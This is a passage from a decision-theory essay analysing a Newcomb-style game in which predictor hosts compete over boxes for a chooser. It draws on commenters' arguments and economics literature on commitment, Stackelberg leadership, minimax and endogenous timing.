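The hosts benefit from cooperating. When all four are helpful, each expects a quarter of the prize. Suppose one host bets on box 1 but puts no money in the first two boxes. The chooser then refuses box 1, and the host gets nothing unless all three rivals also bet on box 1. That happens one time in eight, and the four hosts then share the prize because none of them is right. The host's expected share falls from 1/4 to 1/32.

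Chris_Leong doubted that the hosts would end up cooperating and described another possible equilibrium. Two hosts put their grenades in box 1 and bet on box 2, while the other two put theirs in box 2 and bet on box 1. The chooser refuses both boxes, so nobody predicts correctly and the hosts draw. He thought no host could do better by changing its strategy alone.

But eva_ pointed out that a host could do better by putting its grenade in box 5 and its money in box 1 or 2, then betting on box 3 or 4. It would be the only helpful host, so the chooser would take the box it had bet on and the host would win outright. Every host therefore has a reason to abandon Chris_Leong's pattern. Chris_Leong replied that he had forgotten a host could put its money in one box and bet on another.

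This answers the objection but also exposes a weakness in the policy. The chooser checks where a host has put its money and grenade, but not whether it has bet on the box that holds its money. Suppose all four hosts put their money in box 1, their grenades in box 5, and their bets on box 3. All of them are helpful, so the chooser takes box 3, which is empty. A host that moved its bet would be outnumbered three to one and would lose, so this is a Nash equilibrium in which the chooser gets nothing.

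The chooser could require a helpful host to bet on the box that contains its money, but then Chris_Leong's pattern would be an equilibrium after all. A host that wanted to abandon the pattern would have to bet on box 1 or 2, and the chooser would refuse both because at least one unhelpful host would still be betting on each. Replying to him, eva_ acknowledged that the strategy probably still had problems. The $275 is best read as what the chooser gets if the hosts settle into the intended pattern, which the policy doesn't guarantee.

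### Drawing all the money into one box

The hosts have $400 between them, and Dacyn asked why an FDT chooser couldn't get all of it into box 1. Dacyn proposed that she take box 1 with probability

1 − (400 − x)ε,

where x is the number of dollars in box 1 and ε is a very small positive number. For example, let ε be 0.0001. She then takes box 1 for certain if it holds $400, with probability 0.99 if it holds $300, and with probability 0.96 if it is empty. Box 1 is by far the likeliest choice in every case, so every host should bet on it. Each of them, Dacyn argued, should then want its bet to be as safe as possible and put its $100 in box 1.

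The last step fails because the hosts are competing only with one another. If all four bet on box 1, they draw whether or not she takes it, because they are either all right or all wrong. Each host gets a quarter of the prize either way, so none of them cares whether the probability that she takes box 1 is 0.96 or 1, and none has a reason to put money in it. Another participant made this point in reply, adding that if the hosts preferred all being right to all being wrong, their game wouldn't be zero-sum. The next commenter conceded the point.

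The proposal would work if the show paid each host a fixed prize for a correct prediction, whatever the others did. With ε at 0.0001, putting $100 in box 1 would raise a host's chance of the prize by one percentage point, so all four would do it and the chooser would get $400. But then the hosts would no longer be rivals. Under the post's rules, they are just as indifferent about their grenades, since a grenade in box 1 wouldn't change the draw, and Dacyn's formula has the chooser take box 1 almost every time without checking for a grenade.

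In the four-box game, the hosts can't all win because each has a different box, so every host always has a reason to influence the choice. The FDT policy in the five-box game preserves some of this rivalry by offering two boxes. As long as the hosts can't tell which one the others will pick, each may end up in the minority, whereas with a single box they all know that they will draw.

Another commenter suggested that the chooser still take the fullest safe box, but break ties in favor of the highest number. This would give the hosts a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without communicating because each expects the others to pick it. All four hosts would then put their bets and money on box 5. The commenter had imperfect predictors in mind, but the grenades still make the arrangement unstable. A host could put its grenade in box 5 and its bet and money on box 4. The chooser would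 then avoid box 5. If box 4 had no grenade, she would take it and this host alone would win. If box 4 had a grenade, no host would have bet correctly, and this host would get the same quarter share as before.

### Hosts that reason alike

The $301 in the four-box game depends on each host taking its rivals' contributions as given and asking whether adding $100 would improve its own chances. Dacyn noted that this is CDT reasoning, and that hosts using FDT might not follow it. If the four hosts run the same decision procedure, each knows that the others will make the same choice it does. Whether they all fill their rivals' boxes or none do, each wins a quarter of the time.

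Such hosts gain nothing from any particular decision, so even a trivial preference can settle it. One commenter argued that if the hosts know they are alike and very slightly prefer to spend less, every box will hold $1 whatever the chooser does. A policy of taking the emptiest box would then get her no more than CDT does.

In reply to Dacyn, eva_ agreed that FDT doesn't determine what to do in a symmetric zero-sum game against copies of oneself, but thought it was still better to reach the draw by playing well than by playing badly on purpose. This view has some support if the hosts aren't completely certain that they are alike. When the chooser takes the emptiest box, filling rivals' boxes never lowers a host's chance of winning, and it raises that chance if a rival acts differently. So a host who has any doubt about the others, and doesn't care about saving money, should fill their boxes.

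Dacyn also questioned the assumption that the chooser comes first in logical time, with the hosts responding to her policy. This led Dacyn and eva_ to disagree about whether a host should commit itself before predicting her.

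## The view that a predictor loses nothing by waiting

Dacyn argued that if the hosts move first in logical time, each should bind itself to favor its own box. In the four-box game, each host would then give its rivals nothing, so every box would hold $1 and an FDT chooser would do no better than a CDT chooser. eva_ agreed that a host should give nothing if it expects a CDT chooser, but saw no reason for it to commit to that, because hosts "don't lose anything by retaining the ability to select a better strategy later", after they have read the chooser's mind.

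A host that commits too early can certainly lose. Suppose one host has to decide in advance whether to give $100 to every rival or nothing to any of them. Its three rivals wait, predict the chooser, and do whatever suits her policy, which is to take either the fullest box or the emptiest. Neither she nor the rivals react to the first host's commitment. Its chances of winning are then:

| | Chooser takes the fullest box | Chooser takes the emptiest box |
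|---|---|---|
| Host commits to giving nothing | 25% | 0% |
| Host commits to giving $100 to each rival | 0% | 25% |
| Host waits and predicts | 25% | 25% |

If the host has committed to giving nothing and the chooser takes the emptiest box, the host's own box holds $301 while the others hold $201, so the host never wins. If it has committed to giving and she takes the fullest box, its own box holds $1 and the others hold $101, so it loses again. When she is equally likely to take the emptiest or the fullest box, either commitment cuts the host's chance of winning from 25% to 12.5%.

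eva_ had another reason for thinking that the hosts needn't commit, which is that they compete only with one another. Each wins a quarter of the time whether all four bind themselves to giving nothing or all four wait and respond to an FDT chooser. The extra $300 she gets if they wait costs them nothing, so they have no motive to talk her out of her policy. Any gain that one host makes by committing has to come from the other hosts.

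### Keeping options open

The argument depends on a general principle about options. Let S be the set of moves still open to a host that has committed itself, and let T be the larger set open to a host that waits, which includes everything in S. Write r for what everyone else does and u(s, r) for the host's payoff from move s. Then:

max over T of u(s, r) ≥ max over S of u(s, r)

If the others do r whether the host waits or commits, the host loses nothing by waiting, because the best move in S is also in T. But if they do r when it waits and r′ when it commits, the host can get the maximum of u(s, r) over T by waiting and the maximum of u(s, r′) over S by committing, and either can be larger.

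The contract to fight a price war benefits the shopkeeper only because the newcomer reads it and stays out. If she were going to enter anyway, the contract would cut the shopkeeper's payoff from 2 to 0. Likewise, contracting to fill box B would cost the single host $1,000,000 if the chooser were going to one-box anyway.

Reading the chooser's mind, like keeping options open, gives the host more strategies. The host in the first table has two moves, giving and withholding. If it can't tell which chooser it faces, those are its only strategies. If it can tell, it has four: always give, always withhold, or give to only one kind of chooser, which can be either kind. The first two are the commitments in the table, so the predicting host can still do whatever the committed host would have done. Gossner's *Ability and knowledge* (2010) proves that more information gives a player more strategies,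 and that any enlargement of a player's set of strategies can be represented as a gain in information.

### When moving second pays

Matching pennies is the simplest game in which a player gains by waiting. If the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, a player who sees the other's coin before choosing gets 1, compared with an average of 0 when neither player sees the other's coin.

Moving second can also be an advantage when the players' interests partly coincide. Suppose two shops sell 16 customers similar goods that cost nothing to supply. At equal prices each shop serves 8 customers, and a shop loses one customer to its rival for each $1 it charges above the rival's price. If the shops charge p₁ and p₂, the first shop's profit is p₁(8 − p₁ + p₂), and its best reply to p₂ is (8 + p₂)/2.

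- If they set prices at the same time, both charge $8 and earn $64.
- If the first shop commits to a price, it does best to charge $12. The second shop replies with $10 and serves 10 customers, which leaves 6 for the first. The leader earns $72 and the follower $100.

Both shops gain from the higher prices, but the follower gains more because it can undercut the leader. The follower would have earned $96 by matching the leader's $12 price. Undercutting earns it $4 more and costs the leader $24.

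The result is different when firms choose how much to produce. Suppose two producers, again without costs, bring q₁ and q₂ units to a market where the price is 12 − q₁ − q₂. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one chooses first, it produces 6, the follower's best response is to produce 3, and the price falls to 3, so the leader earns 18.

| | Leader earns | Follower earns | Each earns if they move together |
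|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing prices | 72 | 100 | 64 |
| Choosing quantities | 18 | 9 | 16 |

Esther Gal-Or's *First Mover and Second Mover Advantages* (1985) traced this difference to whether a player's best reply is to move in the same direction as its rival or the opposite one. The second mover earns more in games like price competition between shops, where the best reply to a rival's price increase is to raise one's own price. If producers are choosing output instead, the best reply to a rival's increase is to cut back, and the first mover earns more.

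*Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010) shows that, in certain symmetric two-firm games, moving second is either the best position for a firm or the worst. These games have a single symmetric equilibrium, and a firm's payoff when it plays its best reply either steadily rises or steadily falls with its rival's choice. The follower then earns either more than the leader or less than it would have earned if both firms had moved at the same time.

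In the price game, only one firm can have the advantage of moving second. If both shops wait, they end up setting prices at the same time and earn $64 each. A shop that expects its rival to keep waiting would do better to lead and earn $72. In the 2003 version of his paper, von Stengel notes that it is hard to explain who would go first in these games, since both players want the same position. One possible answer is that the stronger player goes first. Karp, Schmidt and Streekstra (2024), in *Electoral competition with endogenous leadership*, model an election in which moving second is an advantage. The two candidates can announce a policy at any moment, and they differ in their appeal to voters and in how competently they would carry out their policies. Often there is only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the stronger candidate announces first and shifts toward the status quo.

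The hosts don't have this problem, at least not in the same form, because they are waiting to read the chooser, not each other, and all four can do that at once. But this difference also makes the price game weaker evidence for eva_'s view, since the follower in that game gains by responding to a competitor. A closer comparison would be a host that saw what its rivals had put in the boxes before acting.

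Going first can also give away information. In *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information* (1987), Gal-Or returns to firms that choose quantities, but gives them private information about demand. The leader's output reveals what it knows, so it produces less to make demand look low. The follower can still work out the truth unless the leader's information is worthless. In a wide range of cases the follower does better than the leader, even though quantity games normally favor the leader. A host that moved money early could also show its rivals what it had learned about the chooser. This wouldn't matter to hosts who can all predict her perfectly, but it could matter to weaker predictors who have noticed different things about her.

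### Can knowing more do harm?

The quantity game seems to contradict the principle about options. The follower earns 9 after seeing the leader's output, but would have earned 16 if neither had seen the other's. According to *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014), this is a standard case of harmful information, and the second mover is worse off for seeing the first move in games where moving first is an advantage.

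But once the leader has produced 6, looking helps the follower. A follower who didn't look and produced the usual 4 would sell at a price of 2 and earn 8 instead of 9. The follower is hurt because the leader, knowing it would look, produced 6 instead of 4.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that people who claim information can hurt are usually comparing equilibria of two different games. He puts both games inside one larger game, in which the other players don't know for certain which of the two they are playing. In this larger game, if only one player becomes better informed, that player is never worse off in equilibrium.

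This only partly supports eva_'s case. Reading the chooser's mind can't hurt a host if nobody changes their behavior because of it. In these games, though, the chooser knows that the hosts can read her mind, and the FDT chooser picks her policy for that reason. The hosts still do equally well, but only because her policy treats them all alike.

### Why commitment gains nothing in a two-player zero-sum game

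There is one class of games in which waiting never costs anything, even if the other player knows about it and responds. These are the two-player zero-sum games. Let u be the leader's payoff, so that the follower gets −u. Suppose the leader openly commits to a mixed strategy p, and the follower answers with the strategy q that is worst for the leader. The most that the leader can then secure is the maximum over p of the minimum over q of u(p, q). John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 establishes that, when each player has finitely many moves,

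max over p of min over q of u(p, q) = min over q of max over p of u(p, q) = v,

where v is the value of the game, the amount the leader would also get in any Nash equilibrium of simultaneous play. The best open commitment therefore earns exactly v, which the leader would have had without it.

Other commitments can earn less. In matching pennies, a leader who commits to heads with probability p averages −|2p − 1| against a follower who knows p. This is 0 when p is 0.5, −0.2 when p is 0.6, and −1 when p is 1. For fixed moves, Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) show in *Lecture 12* that a player who must show her coin first can guarantee only −1, while one who sees the other coin first gets 1. In a game that has an equilibrium in fixed moves, these two amounts are equal, and a player loses nothing by committing to the right move.

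eva_'s conclusion follows from the follower's side of the argument. Whatever p the leader picks, a best reply holds the leader to v or less, so the follower gets at least −v. She could get −v by ignoring the commitment and playing her equilibrium strategy, so being able to respond cannot leave her worse off.

Osborne and Rubinstein give a related exercise about a two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium in fixed moves. If a new rule forbids one player to use one of her actions, her payoff can't be higher in any such equilibrium of the new game. Her equilibrium payoff is the highest of her worst-case payoffs, one for each action, and removing an action can't raise that maximum. Osborne and Rubinstein then ask for a counterexample in a game that isn't zero-sum. The shopkeeper's contract is one, because it removes an action and raises his payoff from 2 to 5.

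Without the zero-sum condition, committing can be better than moving simultaneously. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that in finite two-player games, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in the simultaneous game, comparing the whole range of equilibrium payoffs. The leaders in the table above, who earn 72 rather than 64 and 18 rather than 16, fit this pattern. The theorem doesn't compare leading with following, so it doesn't conflict with the follower's $100.

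### From two players to several hosts

The minimax argument doesn't apply directly to the hosts' game, even though the game is zero-sum among the hosts and even if the chooser's policy never changes. Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives a player the same payoff, but with more players the payoff can differ between equilibria. In the four-box game with a CDT chooser, a host wins a quarter of the time if nobody gives anything, but it always wins in the equilibrium where its three rivals fund its box.

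A host's equilibrium payoff may also exceed what it can guarantee. Suppose two hosts put $100 each in a third host's box. That box holds $201, the fourth host's box holds $1, and the fourth host loses to a CDT chooser whether it committed or waited. *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (2024) examines symmetric games in which one player faces a coalition of all the others. The ordinary equilibrium result, the coalition's best result with partial communication, and its best result with full communication may be equal or different, in any combination. A single value like v therefore no longer determines what a host can expect. Von Stengel and Zamir also found that most of their conclusions about leadership fail with three or more players.

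Reducing the number of hosts to two removes these difficulties but leaves the chooser. Suppose hosts A and B each have a box containing $1 and may put $100 in the other's box. If the chooser takes the fullest box and breaks ties at random, A's chance of winning is:

| | B gives | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A gives | 1/2 | 0 |
| A withholds | 1 | 1/2 |

This is a two-player game in which the chances always add up to 1, so the minimax argument applies as in a zero-sum game. A should withhold, its value is one half, and it gains nothing by announcing its decision in advance. If the chooser takes the emptiest box instead, A should give, and its value is again one half. eva_ is right that under either policy a host loses nothing by waiting to find out which policy it faces.

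The theorem assumes, however, that the payoffs in the table stay the same when A commits. The chooser's policy determines those payoffs, and she is also a player, trying to get as much money as she can. Her winnings range from $1 to $101, while the hosts' chances always add up to 1, so the game among all three isn't zero-sum. She also doesn't have to treat the hosts alike. If she always took A's box, A's value would be 1 and B's would be 0, whatever either of them did afterwards.

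Committing could therefore help A if she learned of the commitment and changed her policy in A's favor. She might do this if it gave B a reason to add money to the box she was going to take. Dacyn answered eva_ with a two-host example of this kind, in which the host that waits almost always loses.

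## The view that a host gains by committing first

Dacyn first put the argument in general terms, with a single host that decides which box, x, to make attractive. The chooser has a rule, f, that says which box she takes for each x. Because the host can read her mind, it can choose x based on her whole rule, so x = g(f), where g is the host's rule.

If the chooser's rule f comes first in logical time, the host has to take it as given. If the host's rule g comes first, the chooser picks f knowing how the host would respond to each option, so any g that varies with f lets her influence the host. Dacyn concluded that the best g is a constant, "always reward my own box", which gives the same x for every f. The chooser can't move the money by adopting a different rule, so she takes the box that has it. An FDT chooser then gets the same outcome as a CDT chooser.

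This is right for a lone host that can make its own box the best one. The chooser is then certain to take that box, so no other g can do better. But in the four-box game a host can't add money to its own box. Dacyn took "reward my own box" to mean putting nothing in the others, and if all four hosts do that, every box holds $1 and the chooser has no reason to prefer one. The general argument therefore doesn't show that a host beats its rivals by committing, although Dacyn's two-host example does.

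### The two-host example

Two hosts, A and B, can again put $100 only in each other's $1 boxes. A commits never to put money in B's box. B makes no commitment. Dacyn has the chooser respond to this by taking A's box with probability 1 − xε, where x is now the number of dollars in A's box and ε is a very small positive number. With ε at 0.0001, B faces these chances:

| | A's box holds | She takes A's box | She takes B's box |
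|---|---|---|---|
| B withholds | $1 | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| B gives | $101 | 98.99% | 1.01% |

B puts $100 in A's box because giving raises its chance of winning from ε to 101ε, though it still almost always loses. If neither host had committed, B's chance would have been one half.

Dacyn put the chooser's payoff at about $101. That is the most the rules allow, because A's box starts with $1 and only B can add to it. Her exact expectation is $101 − $10,100ε, since she gives up $100 whenever she takes B's box. This is $99.99 when ε is 0.0001 and approaches $101 as ε shrinks.

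Her rule is very nearly the best reply to A's commitment. B's box will hold $1 whatever she does, so she can get more only if B fills A's box and she then takes it. If she always took A's box, B would have no reason to fill it. She has to leave B a better chance when it gives than when it withholds, and the smaller she makes that chance, the more she expects to win. No rule is strictly best, because a smaller ε always does better, but no rule can earn her more than $101, and Dacyn's can get as close to that as she likes.

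Once A has committed, if she kept her old policy of taking the emptiest box, B would put $100 in A's box to make its own the emptier, and she would take B's box and leave with $1. She therefore gains about $100 by switching to a policy that works against B.

A profits from giving up an option because its commitment makes A's box the only one that can hold a prize. B can still respond, but no response can put money in B's box.

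A would gain nothing from the same commitment if the chooser followed CDT. She would take the fullest box, so B would withhold whether or not A had committed, and each host would win half the time. The commitment helps A only because the FDT chooser adjusts her policy to it.

### When both hosts can commit

Dacyn added that B would have done better to make the same commitment as A. Both boxes would then hold $1 and, by symmetry, the chooser would take each half the time. If neither host commits, she takes the emptier box, both hosts give, and she gets $101. Each cell below gives A's chance of winning, then B's, then roughly what the chooser gets.

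| | B commits | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A commits | 1/2, 1/2, $1 | 1 − 101ε, 101ε, $101 |
| A waits | 101ε, 1 − 101ε, $101 | 1/2, 1/2, $101 |

If B waits, A raises its chance of winning from one half to almost 1 by committing. If B commits, A raises its chance from almost 0 to one half by committing too. Committing is therefore A's better move whatever B does, provided 101ε is less than one half, and the same is true for B. So both commit, and each wins half the time, as they would if neither had committed.

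The chooser loses almost nothing when one host commits, because she can still get the other to fill a box for her. When the second host also commits, she can no longer get either to fill a box, and her winnings fall from $101 to $1.

eva_ had argued that the hosts compete only with one another and so have no motive to talk the chooser out of her policy. That is true of the hosts as a group, since their chances always add up to 1. But each host separately has a motive to commit, because it can take almost all of its rival's chances by doing so.

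Dacyn didn't extend the example to the four hosts of the original post, but the same reasoning works there. A host that has committed to giving nothing can still receive $100 from every host that hasn't. A waiting host can't fund itself, so its box can hold $100 less. The chooser therefore favors the hosts that have committed and leaves the others a tiny chance of winning in return for filling those boxes. If she treats all committed hosts alike, the results are approximately:

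| Hosts that commit | Chooser gets | Each committed host wins | Each waiting host wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $301 | – | 1/4 |
| 1 | $301 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | $201 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | $101 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | $1 | 1/4 | – |

A host that is still waiting does better by committing, however many others have already done so. All four hosts therefore commit, and each ends up with the quarter share it started with, while the chooser has lost $300.

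All of this assumes that the chooser learns of the commitments before she decides on her policy, and that she then picks the best policy given those commitments instead of refusing to reward a host that commits.

### Binding oneself in bargaining

The idea that a player can gain by giving up freedom is older than the debate over Newcomb's problem. Schelling (1956) wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He recalled in 1993, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he had the idea as a graduate student while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, "not the book itself".

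In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The seller knows what it is worth to him, so his refusal to pay more isn't convincing. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than not buying. If the seller would rather have $16,000 than no sale, she accepts his offer.

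Schelling then imagined a culture in which everyone treats "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, so whoever makes the first firm offer gets the best price the other side will accept. But suppose a buyer and seller bargain by letter, and an offer binds its writer once he signs it. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives. If the buyer has bound himself to pay no more than $16,000 and the seller to accept no less than $19,000, they can't trade, and both lose.

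Dacyn's hosts don't run this risk, because the chooser has to take somebody's box and two committed hosts still share the prize. Committing is therefore more attractive to them than to Schelling's bargainers, who each have to consider that the other may already have committed.

Schelling's buyer also differs from A in that he puts pressure directly on the person he is bargaining with, whereas A gains at B's expense through the chooser, who turns against B. Schelling also pointed out that the seller might pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. By the same reasoning, A's commitment is firm only to the extent that A cannot accept a release from it.

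### Two producers who both want to lead

Economists usually study the gain from committing first in markets where firms choose how much to produce, and they call the firm that commits first the Stackelberg leader. *To commit or not to commit* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 1999) uses a market where two firms produce a total output of Q, each unit costs 6 to produce, and the price is 30 − Q.

If both firms choose at the same time, each produces 8 and earns 64. If one leads, it produces 12 and earns 72, while the follower produces 6 and earns 36.

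The commitment has to be binding, because once the follower has settled on 6, the leader would do better to cut back to 9, which would earn it 81. A follower who expected that cut would produce more than 6.

If both firms commit to the leader's output of 12, total output is 24 and the price is 6. That price only just covers the cost, so neither firm makes a profit. A firm should therefore commit only if it expects the other to wait.

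In *Endogenous timing in duopoly games* (1988, published in a journal in 1990), Hamilton and Slutsky let the firms decide when to move. They used two versions of the game, and later experimenters tested both.

In the version with action commitment, each firm either commits to an output in the first period, without knowing whether its rival is doing the same, or waits and sees what the rival did. Huck and colleagues explain that this game has three equilibria in which neither firm randomises. In two of them, one firm commits to 12 and the other waits and produces 6. In the third, both commit to 8, but either firm would have done at least as well by waiting, whatever its rival did, and sometimes better. For example, if its rival commits to 12, a firm that commits to 8 earns 32, while a firm that waits earns 36.

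The two firms are identical, so nothing determines which should lead. The experimental game, which allowed only whole numbers of units, also has an equilibrium in which each firm commits to 10 units with probability 2/5 and waits with probability 3/5. Competing for the lead in this way earns each firm 58 on average, less than the 64 each would earn if both always waited.

In the version with observable delay, the firms announce when they will produce before either decides how much. Moving early earns a firm 72 instead of 64 if its rival moves late, and 64 instead of 36 if its rival moves early. Both therefore move early, and since neither sees the other's output before choosing its own, each earns 64, the same as if both had moved late.

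| | Both wait | One commits, the other waits | Both commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers commit to an output of 12 | 64, 64 | 72, 36 | 0, 0 |
| Producers choose only when to move | 64, 64 | 72, 36 | 64, 64 |
| Hosts commit to giving nothing | 1/2, 1/2 | about 1, about 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The hosts commit to an action, as in the version with action commitment, but their chances follow the pattern of the version with observable delay. Each host does best by committing, whatever the rival does, but neither gains if both commit. The two games differ in how they affect customers. Producers bring the same 16 units to market whether both move early or both move late, whereas the chooser loses her $100 when both hosts commit.

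Adding more producers doesn't restore the leader-follower arrangement. Huck and colleagues cite a 1998 result by Matsumura that, in the version with action commitment, at least all but one of the firms choose the first period. With four producers, that means three or four early movers. In the same market, a lone leader facing three followers would earn 36, compared with 23 for each firm when all four move together, but two leaders facing two followers would earn only about 21 each. Two committed hosts facing two waiting ones still win half the time each, twice their original share, so hosts gain from leading in a case where producers would not.

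Economists have also tried to say in general when players want to move first. In *Endogenous Timing in Two-Player Games*, Amir (1995) used a counterexample to correct Hamilton and Slutsky. He showed that predicting the order of moves requires each player's payoff, not just their best reply, to steadily rise or fall with the other's action. *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions* (2010) concludes that if the simultaneous and the sequential game each have exactly one equilibrium, whether players gain by going first or have a reason to go second depends only on how each player's action affects the other's payoff.

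In the hosts' game, the direction of this effect depends on the chooser's policy. A harms B by withholding if she takes the fullest box, but helps B if she takes the emptiest. Until her policy is settled, it is undetermined whether one host's move is good or bad for the other, so these results can't predict which host will want to go first.

### What people do when they can commit

Huck and colleagues had 30 students play the version with action commitment for 30 rounds with changing partners. They committed early in 61% of their decisions, but chose the leader's output of 12 in only about a tenth of those cases and chose 8 and 10 far more often.

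Leaders had good reason to be cautious, because followers tended to punish those who produced a lot. A follower's best reply falls by half a unit for each unit the leader adds, but the straight line that best fits followers' actual choices rises slightly, as 6.98 + 0.154q, where q is the leader's output. When the leader produces 12, that line puts the follower's output at about 8.8 instead of 6. The leader then earns about 38, much less than the 64 from simultaneous play, and the follower earns about 28 instead of the 36 from the best reply.

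Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005), in *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly*, tested the version with observable delay, where moving early is best whatever the rival does. Among participants who changed partners each round, the share choosing the early period rose from 57% in the first ten rounds to 72% in the last ten. Among fixed pairs, it stayed at about half. Fonseca and colleagues link these results to other experiments in which people preferred to put off a decision even though they would learn nothing by waiting.

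The experiments are weak evidence about the hosts, who are superintelligent and care only about winning, so they wouldn't accept a lower chance of winning to punish a rival. But the experiments do show how much a leader depends on others accepting its commitment as fixed and adapting to it. In Dacyn's example, the chooser is the one who has to adapt, and the rules don't specify that she is less willing to punish than the students in Berlin were.

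### From one follower to two

The best general support for committing first is the theorem that, in a finite two-player game, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in simultaneous play. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that this holds even when the comparison includes correlated equilibria, in which players may follow recommendations from a shared random signal. Except in special cases involving ties, the leader has only one possible equilibrium payoff.

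The basic reason is that the leader can always commit to the strategy it would have played in a Nash equilibrium, and the follower's equilibrium strategy is then a best reply. If the follower has other best replies that are worse for the leader, the leader can usually shift its probabilities slightly to make the follower prefer the one the leader wants. Dacyn's ε is a shift of this kind. The chooser, who leads B, uses a tiny difference in probability to make B prefer giving to withholding.

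A commitment doesn't always create a new outcome. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that, again apart from special cases, if the leader's best commitment is a fixed move, that move and the follower's reply already form a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise the leader would have a better move against the same reply, and could earn more by committing to make that move with a probability too small to change the reply. The shopkeeper's contract to fight is an example. The game already had two equilibria, including one in which the shopkeeper plans to fight and the newcomer stays out, and the contract only determined which one the players would reach.

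A's commitment works similarly. Without it, the chooser could earn about $101 either by favoring A and having B fill A's box or by treating the hosts alike. After A commits, she can earn that much only by favoring A.

These theorems cover one leader and one follower, but A has two followers, the chooser and B. With three players, most of what von Stengel and Zamir found no longer holds. An example shows how a leader can lose by committing first. A guard watches either the north gate or the south gate. Two smugglers, who can't communicate, succeed only if both come to the same gate and the guard is at the other one.

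- If all three move at the same time, they can reach an equilibrium in which each tosses a coin. The smugglers meet half the time, and half of those times the gate is unguarded, so they succeed one time in four. No equilibrium gives them a better chance.
- If the guard openly commits to tossing a coin, the smugglers can both simply go to the north gate, and neither has any reason to go elsewhere. They now succeed half the time.

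Before the guard committed, the smugglers couldn't rely on the north gate, because the guard would have gone there too. By committing, the guard gave up the ability to punish them for being predictable. With one smuggler, committing to the coin toss would have left the guard no worse off, because the game would have been a two-player zero-sum game.

A's gain from committing also depends on how its followers respond to each other. Dacyn assumed that the chooser sets her policy and B then does the best it can. The result is very different if B can also commit, and not only by copying A.

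### A rule that beats a constant

Suppose A has committed to adding nothing, and B commits to this rule: "I will add $100 to A's box if she takes that box at most 10% of the time, and otherwise I will add nothing." If she accepts, she expects 0.1 × $101 + 0.9 × $1 = $11. If she takes A's box more often than that, both boxes hold $1 and she gets $1. She therefore accepts, and B wins nine times out of ten.

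B's rule is a conditional commitment, because what B does depends on what the chooser does. B has to bind itself to this rule. If B instead waited and found that the chooser was using Dacyn's rule, B would fill A's box to get its own 1% chance, and she would not need to offer more.

Dacyn was therefore right that B loses by making no commitment, but wrong that the best rule is always a constant. A rule that varies with the chooser's policy gives her some influence over the host, but it also lets the host influence which policy she picks. Once hosts can commit to such rules, an outcome where both commit to giving nothing is no longer stable, because either could win nine times out of ten by switching to B's rule.

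The more moderate rule "I will give if she takes my box at least half the time" protects a host completely. For simplicity, this assumes that the chooser takes each box with a fixed probability, whatever the boxes hold. If B uses this rule, she can expect at least $51 by taking each box half the time, because B then gives and A's box holds $101. If she takes B's box less often, B gives nothing, and she expects less than $51 even if A gives. So B wins at least half the time, whatever A has committed to.

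If both hosts use the moderate rule, the chooser takes each box half the time and both boxes hold $101, so she leaves with $101. Neither host can do better by changing its own rule. Although the hosts committed first, she gets as much as if they had both waited. All these commitments, constant or conditional, work only on a chooser who takes them as given when she chooses her own policy.

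## The view that the chooser's policy comes first

Dacyn's chooser learns that A has committed and then works out the best policy for that situation. Suppose instead that she settles her policy before either host does anything, and that both hosts can predict it. Let her policy be:

- If exactly one host has committed to giving nothing, take the other host's box.
- Otherwise, take the emptier box, tossing a coin if they hold the same amount.

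If neither host commits, or both do, the results are the same as before. If only A commits, the chooser takes B's box, which still holds $1 because only A could have added to it. Each cell gives A's chance of winning, then B's, then what the chooser gets.

| | B commits | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A commits | 1/2, 1/2, $1 | 0, 1, $1 |
| A waits | 1, 0, $1 | 1/2, 1/2, $101 |

A host who commits alone now always loses. If B waits, committing cuts A's chance of winning from one half to 0. If B commits, A is certain to win by waiting, but wins only half the time by committing too. Waiting is therefore each host's best move whatever the other does, whereas committing was best against Dacyn's chooser. Both hosts wait, and this chooser leaves with $101 without having to punish anyone.

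The same approach works with four hosts. Suppose she never takes a committed host's box while any host is still waiting, and otherwise takes the emptiest box available. The waiting hosts then fill one another's boxes.

| Hosts that commit | Chooser gets | Each committed host wins | Each waiting host wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $301 | – | 1/4 |
| 1 | $201 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | $101 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | $1 | 0 | 1 |
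| 4 | $1 | 1/4 | – |

A host gets nothing by committing unless its three rivals have all committed. Even then it gets only a quarter share, though it could have won outright by waiting.

### What the policy asks of the chooser

The policy is expensive if a host commits anyway. With two hosts, the chooser would get $1 from B's box instead of the almost $101 she would have earned under Dacyn's rule. With four hosts, refusing a lone committer costs her $100. Like the shopkeeper's contract to fight a price war, the policy benefits her only if it usually works as a deterrent, in this case by keeping hosts from committing.

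She could make a milder threat, because she only has to keep a lone committer's chance of winning below one half. Suppose A commits, and her policy is to take A's box 49% of the time if B fills it and 50% of the time if B doesn't. B fills A's box, because that raises B's own chance of winning from 50% to 51%. A wins 49% of the time, slightly less than if it had waited, and she expects 0.49 × $101 + 0.51 × $1 = $50. The milder threat saves her $49 if A commits, but it might not deter a host that slightly overestimates its chances.

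Whether the chooser should refuse a host who alone commits depends on how likely the hosts are to ignore her policy. With probability q, A will commit whatever she does and B will never commit. Otherwise, both hosts respond to her policy.

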